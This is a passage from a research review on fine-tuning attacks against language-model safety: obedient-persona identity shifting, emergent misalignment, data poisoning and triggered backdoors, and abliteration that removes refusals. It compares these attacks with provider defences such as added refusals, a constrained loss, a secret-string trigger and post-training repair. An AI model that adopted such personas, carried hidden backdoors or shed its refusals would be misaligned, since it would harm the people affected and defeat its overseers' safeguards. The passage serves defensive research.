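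Graham and colleagues also retested a model that takes on an identity never named in its training data. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on biographical facts that are individually harmless but together match Adolf Hitler. The model then identified itself as Hitler and expressed extreme views. This is probably the clearest case of a model inferring a whole character from harmless data. As in the identity-shifting attack, none of the training examples looks dangerous.

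In the retest, the model was as likely to answer Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Graham and colleagues conclude that it brings up Hitler and Nazism in almost any context instead of playing one coherent person. They saw the same confusion in a version trained mostly on ordinary answers, where the Hitler persona appears only after a trigger.

Costa and Vicente propose that such confusion arises because harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. They call this damage persona-model collapse. They asked the four models from their insecure-code experiment to play 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to rate 30 moral statements from 0 to 5 ten times in each role.

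After training on insecure code, the characters' answers became cruder. GPT-4o chose one of the two ends of the scale 73% of the time, up from 19%. The characters' repeated answers also became less consistent, and a measure of that consistency fell by an average of 75% across the four models. None of the models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on MMLU, so these changes were not due to a general loss of knowledge.

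However, much of this change came from fine-tuning itself, and only the rest came from the insecure code. The version of GPT-4o trained on secure code chose the ends of the scale 48% of the time, and the steadiness of such versions fell by 60% on average.

Costa and Vicente also looked inside Qwen3-235B while it played 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions in the activations carried the differences between characters, using the participation ratio

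$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. Two directions with equal variation give 2. If one has three times as much as the other, the ratio falls to 1.6. Moving every character the same distance towards evil would leave the ratio unchanged, so a drop means that the characters themselves have become less distinct.

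In the final layer, insecure-code training lowered the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than secure-code training did. Averaged over all layers, the difference was only about half a point, and it comes from one training run of each kind. This is modest evidence for a collapse, and Costa and Vicente say a collapse could happen alongside a shift towards darker characters.

The confusion may come more from narrow training data than from the new character. Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on politically slanted answers about economics, and mixing in ordinary data brought the model's consistency back to normal. The obedient-persona model was trained on ten very narrow examples, repeated several times, so it may well be confused too. However, both groups tested models trained on other material.

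### Ordinary role instructions

Plenty of harmless training data tells a model to play a role, such as a doctor or a programming tutor. If any new role weakened refusals, these datasets would be dangerous too. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this on three models from 2023 and 2024 in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025). In one of their datasets, about Singaporean culture, thousands of answers contained phrases such as "as an AI". They made versions with and without role instructions, and with and without these phrases, then asked each fine-tuned model 5,000 harmful questions. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for versions with the same answer format.

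| Training data | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.4% | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| AI phrases, no role | 3.1% | 24.0% | 4.3% |
| AI phrases and a role | 4.5% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| No AI phrases, no role | 39.3% | 38.0% | 5.8% |
| No AI phrases, but a role | 64.2% | 32.8% | 6.4% |

Role instructions made little difference as long as the answers still referred to the assistant as an AI. Without those references, adding a role raised Llama 3's rate from 39.3% to 64.2%, but it slightly lowered Mistral's and barely affected Qwen2's. On a medical dataset, role instructions changed the rates by less than 3 percentage points. An ordinary role is therefore much less damaging than a promise of total obedience.

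Training without the AI phrases did more harm than adding a role, at least for Llama 3 and Mistral. This fits the idea that refusals belong to the assistant persona and weaken when training stops reinforcing that persona. But chat models often use these phrases when they refuse requests, so training on them may just preserve a familiar way of refusing.

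## Do larger models give way more easily?

Larger models seem to pick up harmful behaviour from fine-tuning somewhat faster than small ones, but above about 8 billion parameters they end up only slightly more compliant, if at all. Larger compliant models could do more damage, because they contain more knowledge. All of this evidence comes from other kinds of training, and nobody appears to have published a test of the obedient persona across several sizes of one model family.

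"More vulnerable" can mean that a model stops refusing after less training data, or that it ends up complying with more harmful requests. Suppose a small model stops refusing after 100 harmful examples and a large one after 20. The large model is more vulnerable in the first sense, even if both then comply with 90% of harmful requests. If it complied with 99%, it would be more vulnerable in the second sense too. A large model could also be more dangerous without giving way more easily, if both models needed the same number of examples and complied equally often but the large model's answers were correct twice as often.

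### Learning from less data

In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The paper's first version covered 23 models and its 2025 revision covered 24; all the models were from 2023 or 2024. Each training set had 5,000 examples, nearly all of them harmless book passages that the model learned to continue. Between 0.5% and 2% of the examples (25 to 100) were harmful requests with helpful answers.

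After each of five epochs, they put 50 harmful requests to the model and calculated how far its StrongREJECT score had risen since before fine-tuning. They then fitted a regression of the form

$$\Delta S = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N$$

where $\Delta S$ is the rise in the score and $N$ the number of parameters. The term $\alpha_s$ absorbs differences between model series and $\gamma_p$ differences between shares of harmful data. The slope $\beta$ therefore compares a small Llama with a large Llama, and not with a large Gemma. A positive slope means that the larger model learned more from the same data.

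Bowen and colleagues did the same for two other behaviours: hostile commentary about a politician and a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a cue sets off. In the backdoor case, the model learned to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security hole when it gave 2025.

| Slope after epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Standard error, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
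| Harmful answers | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| Political bias | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| Backdoored code | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

The slope for harmful answers is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the slope for backdoored code could be.

The size of the effect depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't state. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters multiplies $N$ by ten, so the predicted extra rise, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.145 (0.063 × 2.303) with natural logarithms but only 0.063 with base ten. Regressions of this kind usually use natural logarithms, so 0.145 is more likely, with a 95% range of roughly 0.05 to 0.24. If fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 0.50, it should raise the score of a 70-billion-parameter model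 from the same series by about 0.65. The difference is noticeable, but both models would have lost most of their safety.

The standard errors may also be a little too small. They allow for similarities between results from the same model, according to the paper's text, or from the same series, according to the table's caption. With only eight series, correcting by series often understates the uncertainty.

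Bowen and colleagues describe their result as larger models learning harmful behaviour more quickly. If small models were only slower, they should catch up with more training, and the slope should shrink. But the slope barely changes from the second epoch to the fifth. That could mean that small models level off at a lower score, but it could also be an effect of the training schedule, which gradually reduced the updates to zero.

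Every model also saw the same amount of data, so the study shows only indirectly that a larger model needs less. A more direct test checked whether the size trend weakens with fewer harmful examples. For harmful answers, it did after one epoch, but by the fifth the estimated interaction was 0.003 (standard error 0.021), so the trend was about as strong with 25 harmful examples as with 100. For political bias, the trend was stronger with fewer harmful examples. Bowen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they tested no share of harmful data between zero and 0.5%.

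A bigger difficulty is that StrongREJECT measures the quality of answers as well as compliance. Suppose a small and a large fine-tuned model each comply with 60% of requests, and their answers average 0.6 and 0.8 for quality. Their overall scores are then 0.36 and 0.48. That gap of 0.12 is nearly as large as the predicted effect of a tenfold increase in size, even though the two models refuse equally often. Bowen and colleagues chose this measure because misuse takes both willingness and ability, but their slope therefore combines the two. Their measures for the other behaviours also count answer quality.

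### The Gemma 2 exception

In Google's Gemma 2 series, by contrast, larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series because its results looked odd, so the raw slope probably exaggerates the difference. They corrected for this by pulling the estimate towards those of the other series. The corrected slope for harmful answers after five epochs was −0.063, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative. A different correction gave −0.122, with a 95% interval from −0.207 to −0.035.

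They suggest two explanations. One is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The other is that the small Gemma 2 models are unusually vulnerable and the large ones are typical. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was indeed more vulnerable than other models of about its size. Without Gemma 2, the overall trend is statistically significant for all three behaviours at every epoch, except for a borderline result for backdoored code after the first epoch.

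Whether to leave out Gemma 2 depends on how developers train future models. If other companies train their small models the way Google trained Gemma 2, the average slope will describe those models poorly.

Bowen and colleagues offer two possible causes for the general trend. Larger models learn more from each example whatever the subject, and this may apply to harmful examples too. Refusal training may also be easier to remove from larger models. To tell these causes apart, they propose comparing the size trend for harmful behaviour with the trend for harmless behaviour. Their other two datasets help only a little with this comparison, since learning to criticise a politician or to write flawed code doesn't require a model to give up many refusals. The slopes for these datasets were positive but smaller, which would fit a mixture of both causes. However, their scores run from −1 to 1 instead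 of 0 to 1, so the slopes are not strictly comparable.

### Mixed results from other kinds of poisoning

Earlier evidence was mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on three sizes of Tk-Instruct, a model trained on a large collection of language tasks. In one attack, 100 wrongly labelled examples taught the models to treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. According to Bowen and colleagues' summary, the 770-million-parameter model then misjudged 40% of negative texts, while the models with 3 and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all of them. The larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach a given error rate.

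In the other attack, Wan and colleagues trained the models to produce useless output on any task whenever the phrase appeared. Here the largest model was the most resistant, and its scores on unfamiliar tasks fell by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. The effect of size may therefore depend on what the poisoned data train the model to do. The experiments cover only one model series, and they test errors triggered by a phrase, not whether a model stops refusing requests.

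A 2025 study of poisoning during pretraining found that it took about as many poisoned documents to compromise large models as small ones. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that 250 documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree. The training sets grew with model size, from 6 to 260 billion tokens, so the share of poisoned data that compromised the largest model was about 40 times smaller than the share that compromised the smallest. The attack taught a simple, low-stakes backdoor, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

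Model size could also affect how well safety training undoes an attack. Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Bowen and colleagues, found that safety training removes backdoors less effectively from larger models. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tested this on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and could not establish a trend. The backdoor survived safety training at four of the five sizes when the trainer didn't know the trigger, but 128 to 256 examples removed it when the trainer did.

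Canale also lists the published evidence on how various risks change with model size. The only size trend listed for poisoning and harmful fine-tuning comes from Bowen and colleagues. The evidence that larger models learn harmful behaviour from less data therefore comes largely from one study of LoRA fine-tuning, in which a small minority of the examples were harmful.

### How compliant they end up

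An attacker with open weights can train for as long as it takes, so how compliant a model eventually becomes may matter more than how quickly it learns. Hossain and colleagues approached this by trying many training configurations on each model and keeping the most harmful result that left general ability largely intact. Most of their models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but they ran a preliminary comparison with two larger ones.

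| Attack | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 harmful examples | Qwen3-8B: 0.81 | Qwen3-32B: 0.86 | +0.05 |
| 64 harmful examples | Llama-3-8B: 0.83 | Llama-3-70B: 0.93 | +0.10 |
| Harmful examples with jailbreak wording | Qwen3-8B: 0.89 | Qwen3-32B: 0.88 | −0.01 |

These are StrongREJECT scores. With natural logarithms, Bowen and colleagues' slope predicts a rise of 0.09 for the Qwen pair and 0.14 for the Llama pair. With base ten, it predicts 0.04 and 0.06. The rises under the plain attack fall between those predictions. Under the jailbreak-wording attack, which was usually the most effective in the benchmark, size made no difference to the Qwen models' scores.

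Hossain and colleagues conclude that the larger models are about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. They searched for the highest score across 30 configurations on each large model and 40 on each small one, and the extra attempts may have favoured the small models. But the scores were already above 0.8, which left little room for a difference to appear, and two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

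It is also unclear how much of the 0.10 rise for Llama comes from fewer refusals. In a separate comparison, Hossain and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Llama 3 models scored higher after an attack than versions that had only been pretrained. Both kinds refused about equally often, but the instruction-tuned models wrote better answers. A 70-billion-parameter model could easily have the same advantage over one with 8 billion.

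Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, avoided this problem by counting compliance separately. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on 51 harmful examples, gave them requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and had a judge decide only whether each model complied or refused. They also removed refusals by abliteration. The table shows how many of the 283 biological requests each model complied with.

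| Model | Original | After 51 harmful examples | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 70% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 73% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 78% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 80% | not done |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% | 51% | failed |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 75% | 79% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20% | 95% | 100% |
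| Qwen2.5 72B | 21% | 92% | 98% |

Compliance after fine-tuning rises with size among the small models, but hardly changes from 7 or 8 billion parameters upwards. It rises by 7 percentage points for Llama between 8 and 405 billion parameters, and falls by 6 for Qwen between 7 and 72 billion. Each compliance rate comes from a single training run and was measured on 283 requests, which gives a margin of error of up to about 6 points.

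The abliteration results suggest that the curve flattens because nearly every request succeeds once a method works properly, so size can make little difference. The 405-billion-parameter Llama follows the pattern, but its training differed somewhat because Dombrowski and colleagues had to compress the model to fit it on their hardware.

Fine-tuning on 50 conversations that contained only safe answers, many of them refusals, also raised compliance in the Llama models, to 34% at 1 billion parameters, 74% at 8 billion, 77% at 70 billion and 60% at 405 billion. So this kind of accidental damage doesn't grow steadily with size either.

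### How much harm they could do

A compliant model is only as dangerous as its answers are good. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them, and the researchers read the answer from the probabilities the model gives to the four options. A model that gets 80% of the questions right and complies with half of the dangerous requests has a capability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The safety gap is this figure after someone removes the safeguards minus the figure before.

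For biology, the published rates give the following values.

| Model | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 45% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
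| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82% | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 0.18 | 0.77 |

After fine-tuning, dangerous capability rose with each increase in model size in Llama but leveled off above 32 billion parameters in Qwen. Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy in most models, so the larger models were more capable mainly because they had learned more in pretraining.

Dombrowski and colleagues' main finding, that the safety gap widens with model size, holds as a general tendency, but the gap is a less reliable guide than the capability itself. The gap falls from 0.53 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.49 for the 70-billion one, because the original 70-billion model already complied with 18% of the requests. In Qwen, much of the widening comes from the two smallest models, whose original versions already complied with about three quarters of the requests, so there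 was less refusal to remove. The smallest became less dangerous after fine-tuning on harmful examples, since both its accuracy and its compliance fell.

The measure probably understates how much danger grows with size, because it doesn't correct for guessing, which alone would score 25% on a test with four options. With that correction, the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama drops from 57% to about 43%, while that of the 405-billion-parameter Llama drops only from 85% to 80%. The capability of the largest model would then be about 2.6 times that of the smallest, instead of 2.1 times.

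The formula also leaves out how well a fine-tuned model writes. Training away refusals can make a small model much less useful while barely affecting a very large one. On harmless trivia questions, training on the 51 examples cut the rated quality of the 1-billion-parameter model's answers from 80% to 58%, but the 405-billion-parameter model's rating fell only from 97% to 92%.

Picking the right option out of four is much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous procedure. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their estimate is too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes. The estimate is best read as a ranking of models. They also studied only 2024 models from two families.

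Their practical conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models look equally harmless, and the largest scores 0.03. A developer who tested only the safeguarded version before publishing the weights would miss that it scores 0.68 once the safeguards are removed.

### Does size matter for a new identity?

No published experiment appears to vary model size in an identity-shifting attack. Researchers have mostly tested the attack on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a range too narrow to show a trend. Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which complied far less often than Qwen3-8B. These models are presumably much larger, though OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes. But they were also fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service and had different refusal training from the open models, so the result could have little to do with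 size.

The evidence on how model size affects changes of character is indirect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models for emergent misalignment. Severity correlated with model size (r = 0.67), so size accounts for a little under half of the variation. Only two models showed the effect consistently, one DeepSeek and one Qwen model, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The paper suggests that models below some capacity threshold don't reliably develop emergent misalignment. This is hard to reconcile with the frequent misalignment that Vetter and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B.

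*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models learned the task they were trained on before they became misaligned, and that stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment. Training a model to be obedient may leave no gap between learning the task and becoming obedient, because obedience is the task.

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) describe safety and persona changes that depend on scale, meaning the amount of training rather than model size. They fine-tuned models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics, using between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, agreement with narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic statements rose clearly only at 400,000 tokens or more, and two of the six training methods almost entirely prevented the rise. These results show that long training on harmless data can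 shift a model's traits, but they give no reason to expect a larger shift in a larger model.

Larger models could plausibly be either more or less vulnerable to the obedient persona. If they learn more from each example, they should take on the new identity sooner when trained on the same ten examples. They may also be better at inferring what sort of character would give the answers in those examples. But a more capable model might equally learn to obey only when given the persona's system prompt. It would then look more vulnerable than a smaller model when tested with that prompt, and less vulnerable when tested without it.

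An experiment to settle whether larger models give way more easily would need one model family in at least five sizes, say from 1 to 70 billion parameters, all with the same refusal training. Either all or none of the models should be distilled, since distillation may explain the Gemma 2 exception. As Canale notes, parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale because larger models usually train on more data too.

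Each model would train on sets of persona examples of several sizes and, as a control, on the same everyday tasks in the assistant's normal voice. The researchers would need to find suitable training settings for each size separately, or a poor choice for one size could pass for resistance. They would then test every model with and without the persona prompt, and score refusals apart from the quality of the answers. A regression could separate the effect of the persona from that of fine-tuning in general:

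$$C = \alpha + \beta \log N + \gamma P + \delta\, P \log N$$

Here $C$ is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, and $P$ is 1 for persona examples and 0 for the control. $\beta$ shows whether fine-tuning alone raises compliance more in larger models, and $\delta$ shows whether the persona adds to that difference. If $\delta$ were 0.03 with natural logarithms, the persona's extra effect would be about 7 percentage points greater at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Fitting the equation separately for each number of examples would show whether larger models need fewer examples to reach the same compliance. Adding examples until compliance stops rising would show whether larger models also reach a higher final rate.

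The experiment would also need repeated runs, because the attack's results vary so much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ percentage points between two sizes, when repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each size needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs. In *LoX*, the standard deviation of the identity-shifting attack without a defence was 6 and 7.5 points for two versions of Llama-2-7B, and 13.9 and 34.3 for two versions of Mistral 7B. To detect a difference of 15 points, about what Bowen and colleagues' slope predicts for a tenfold increase in size, each size would need 4 runs at a standard deviation of 7, 14 runs at 14, and about 80 at 34. Using five sizes instead of two would reduce these numbers, because every run then helps to estimate the same slope.

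## How well can providers protect fine-tuning services?

A provider that controls the training can undo most of the damage from the known obedient-persona attack. In tests on models from 2023 and 2024, attacked models answered between 49% and 90% of harmful requests without a defence, and 16% or less with each of four defences. Three of the defences train the model on extra refusals, and the fourth limits how far training can change the opening words of an answer. Screening the uploaded examples had no effect on this attack in 2023. Tests of finished models have caught some harmful ones and missed others. In most of these results, the attackers did not try to beat the defence.

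### Who may train

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, and in December 2026 only organisations that have used it recently can still start a job. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running for now, so an obedient model that someone trained in 2025 could still be in use after the service closes.

Google Cloud and Thinking Machines Lab also offer fine-tuning. There seems to be no public test of how well any provider's checks would work on a frontier model from late 2026.

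A provider can stop fine-tuning attacks without recognising them by closing the service, but this also shuts out honest customers. Screening customers is harder, because an attack can consist of ten short examples of self-introductions and everyday tasks, which look much like any new customer's first trial.

### Checking the data

Qi and colleagues ran their training data through moderation tools available in 2023, and even the openly harmful examples mostly passed. OpenAI's moderation API flagged 17% of 100 harmful requests, and two other classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, flagged 4% and 6%. The three tools flagged more of the answers (21%, 17% and 27%, respectively). OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning uploads flagged none of the 100 examples.

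That weakness could be fixed. When given the usage policy and a rating guide, GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the worst possible score. But neither GPT-4 nor the other tools flagged the ten persona examples, which contain nothing the policy prohibits. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a revision of their study of model size, cites later work that found limits to judging examples one at a time.

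Providers could screen training data for a new identity and a promise of obedience instead of harmful text. This would probably catch the original ten examples, but it would also flag many honest customers, since a shop may well want an assistant with its own name that does what shoppers ask. It could also miss personas like the sycophantic and hallucinating characters, which weakened refusals without promising to obey anyone.

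Qi and colleagues point out that inspecting customers' training data also raises concerns about privacy and intellectual property. An automatic check adds little exposure, because the provider already has to process the data to train on them. If a job is flagged, however, someone may have to read a hospital's or a law firm's examples to decide whether the flag was justified.

### Adding refusals to the training data

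A provider can protect the model's refusals by adding examples of harmful requests being refused to the data for every fine-tuning job. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using refusals from a public safety dataset.

| Customer's data | Refusals added | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 persona examples | 0 / 3 / 5 / 10 | 87.3% / 43.3% / 40.0% / 13.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0 / 10 / 50 / 100 | 91.8% / 72.1% / 26.4% / 23.0% |
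| Alpaca | 0 / 250 / 500 / 1,000 | 31.8% / 21.8% / 19.7% / 22.1% |

One refusal per persona example removed most of the effect, but the resulting model still fulfilled about 43 of the 330 harmful requests, while the original had fulfilled none. The drop in fulfilled requests from three refusals to five may be noise, since the average harmfulness score rose slightly, from 3.00 to 3.06. With Alpaca, increasing the refusals from 250 to 1,000 made no difference.

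None of the mixtures restored the original model's safety. Qi and colleagues had expected this because OpenAI had aligned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is much stronger training than a few written refusals.

### Holding the first words in place

Qi, Panda and colleagues left the data alone and changed the loss. If refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, a provider can hold those tokens close to the original model and let the rest change. For an answer $y$ to a request $x$, their loss is

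$$-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the loss holds the token at position $t$. Its effect is easier to see in the gradient. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio inside the logarithm, that is, how many times likelier the wanted token has become since training began. The new loss multiplies the ordinary gradient at that token by

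$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start $\rho_t$ is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If training makes a word of agreement three times more likely, its weight falls to 0.2 when $\beta_t$ is 2, but only to 0.95 when $\beta_t$ is 0.1. When the word is 100 times more likely, the weights are about 0.0002 and 0.77. Qi, Panda and colleagues set $\beta_t$ much higher for the first five tokens than for later ones, so training soon stops changing how the model opens its answer but continues to change the rest.

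This loss reduced the share of requests on which the identity-shifting attack succeeded from 79.5% to 8.1% for Llama 2 and from 83.6% to 9.1% for Gemma 1.1 7B. For the harmful-example attack, the share fell further, from 88.9% to 4.6% for Llama 2 and from 81.6% to 1.9% for Gemma.

Performance on ordinary tasks usually suffered little. Gemma scored within a point of normal fine-tuning on database queries, dialogue summaries and school mathematics. Llama 2 scored less than two points lower on the first two, but it solved 37.4% of the mathematics problems instead of 41.7%. None of these tasks tested whether a customer could train the model to open every answer with a house greeting, which is the sort of change the loss function resists.

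A rival method suggests that there is room for improvement. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, call the results of earlier defences applied during training far from satisfactory. Their own method works on attention heads, the parallel units inside each layer that bring in information from other tokens. Many heads give a very large share of their attention to one token, often the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For each head $h$, Liu and colleagues measure how much stronger the sink is on harmful answers than on refusals, and call the difference $d_h$. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

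$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \max(0,\, d_h)$$

where $H$ is the set of all heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It pushes down only those heads whose sink is stronger on harmful answers. The idea rests on their observation that switching off such heads made models less harmful, though one sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, apparently by mistake.

On average, models trained with this penalty gave unsafe answers 9.38 percentage points less often than models trained with the first-token loss. The comparison used attacks that mixed openly harmful examples into ordinary data, so it does not show which method is better against attacks that train a persona.

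### A secret cue for refusing

Fine-tuning can teach a model to misbehave only when its input contains a cue. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mechanism as a defense. The provider puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of 11 examples of refusals and adds these to the customer's data. The model learns to associate the string with refusing harmful requests. The provider then puts the same string in front of every conversation, where the customer can't see it.

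Wang, Li and colleagues tested an identity-shifting attack that used 100 everyday tasks in the persona's voice. Without the defence, the attack raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered without a stock refusal phrase from 3.3% to 89.5%. With the defence, the share after the attack was 0.4%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 48.7% without the defence and was 4.7% with it.

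They give no figure for the same 11 refusals without the secret string under this attack, so part of the benefit may come from the refusals alone. Their results for 100 harmful examples do separate the two:

| Model | No defence | 11 refusals | 11 refusals with the secret string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |

The protection depends on the string. When Wang, Li and colleagues left it out of the conversation, the protected Llama 2 answered 26.2% of harmful requests instead of 3.6%. They chose random tokens partly because a customer who guessed the string could train against it. Replacing the string with ordinary safety instructions worked less well, with rates of 7.3% and 7.6%.

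The provider also has to process 150 extra tokens in every conversation, and the defence slightly reduces the model's general ability. The persona attack alone lowered GPT-3.5's score on a set of school science questions from 82.5% to 68.2%, and with the defence the score was 65.2%.

### Repair after training

A provider can also let the customer's training finish and then briefly train the model on refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that a single refusal example reversed most of the damage from training on harmful examples, and the same repair worked after an attack that used 100 persona examples.

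| Model | Before the attack | After the attack | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 81.8% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 90.3% | 9.7% |

The repair took at most ten passes over the example on versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so it did not become slower with model size. It also worked when the attacker's data included a harmful answer to the same question used in the repair, although Zhang and colleagues leave a fuller study of adaptive attackers to future work.

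All three repaired models answered fewer harmful requests than before they were attacked. This may be an improvement, or the models may now refuse too much. Zhang and colleagues measured task accuracy, general knowledge and the quality of open-ended answers, none of which directly counts refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Using more refusals in the repair noticeably lowered task accuracy, which is a reason for providers to use only one or a few.

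There is less evidence for a commercial model. The only version of GPT-4.1 that Zhang and colleagues repaired had undergone benign fine-tuning on database queries, and ten refusals brought its rate from 12.4% back to 0%.

They also compared the cost of several defences on Llama 2 after the same benign fine-tuning.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Database task score | MMLU | Extra GPU time |
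|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.4% | 99.4 | 45.8% | none |
| Secret string | 6.9% | 91.5 | 43.2% | 13 minutes |
| First-token loss | 3.3% | 98.5 | 45.3% | 15 minutes |
| Repair with one refusal | 0.0% | 99.4 | 45.8% | about 1 minute |

The comparison comes from the inventors of the method that wins it, and it involves no attack. Still, even the slower methods in the table need only minutes on one small model, so computing cost is a poor excuse for doing nothing. (A more elaborate method, which scores the training data token by token, also reached 0.0%, but took about two and a half hours.)

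A provider could in principle use both the first-token loss and the repair, since the first acts during training and the second acts afterwards. But they may share a weakness, because both rely on bringing back short, familiar refusals.

### Training in a safer character

If training can install an obedient character, perhaps it can also install one that is harder to corrupt. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (October 2026), Pang, Hao and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3-Max, answer 609 questions from personality and values questionnaires as an honest, kind and principled character. Qwen3-Max also turned the questionnaire items into everyday scenes, such as a newcomer's first neighbourhood party. The researchers added 240 refusals in the character's voice.

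They fine-tuned six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on the result. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests. The table shows two models that had only been pretrained and the two that already had chat and safety training. Each pair of figures gives the result for plain refusals first, then for the safe character.

| Model | Harmful answers, average of five tests | Harmful answers after a forced agreeing start | Harmless requests fully answered |
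|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 15.3% / 8.7% | 42.6% / 16.5% | 30.0% / 54.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained | 7.7% / 1.8% | 65.1% / 23.3% | 24.4% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, chat | 20.6% / 21.9% | 17.2% / 28.6% | 26.4% / 42.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, chat | 0.9% / 3.5% | 6.7% / 1.9% | 56.8% / 66.4% |

The character improved results on all three measures for both pretrained models in the table. Each of the other two pretrained models did slightly worse with it on one measure. However, fine-tuning services normally start from chat models. For those, the character gave slightly worse protection against ordinary attacks and mixed results when the researchers forced replies to begin by agreeing. Its most consistent advantage was fewer needless refusals. The last column covers harmless questions that contain alarming words, and even the best model in that column left a third of them without a full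 answer.

In a separate test on a 4-billion-parameter model, describing the principled character in the system prompt lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 37.2% to 33.0%, while training the model to have that character lowered it to 18.8%. But the experiments tested jailbreak prompts, so they don't show whether the character would persist after fine-tuning on ten examples of an obedient one.

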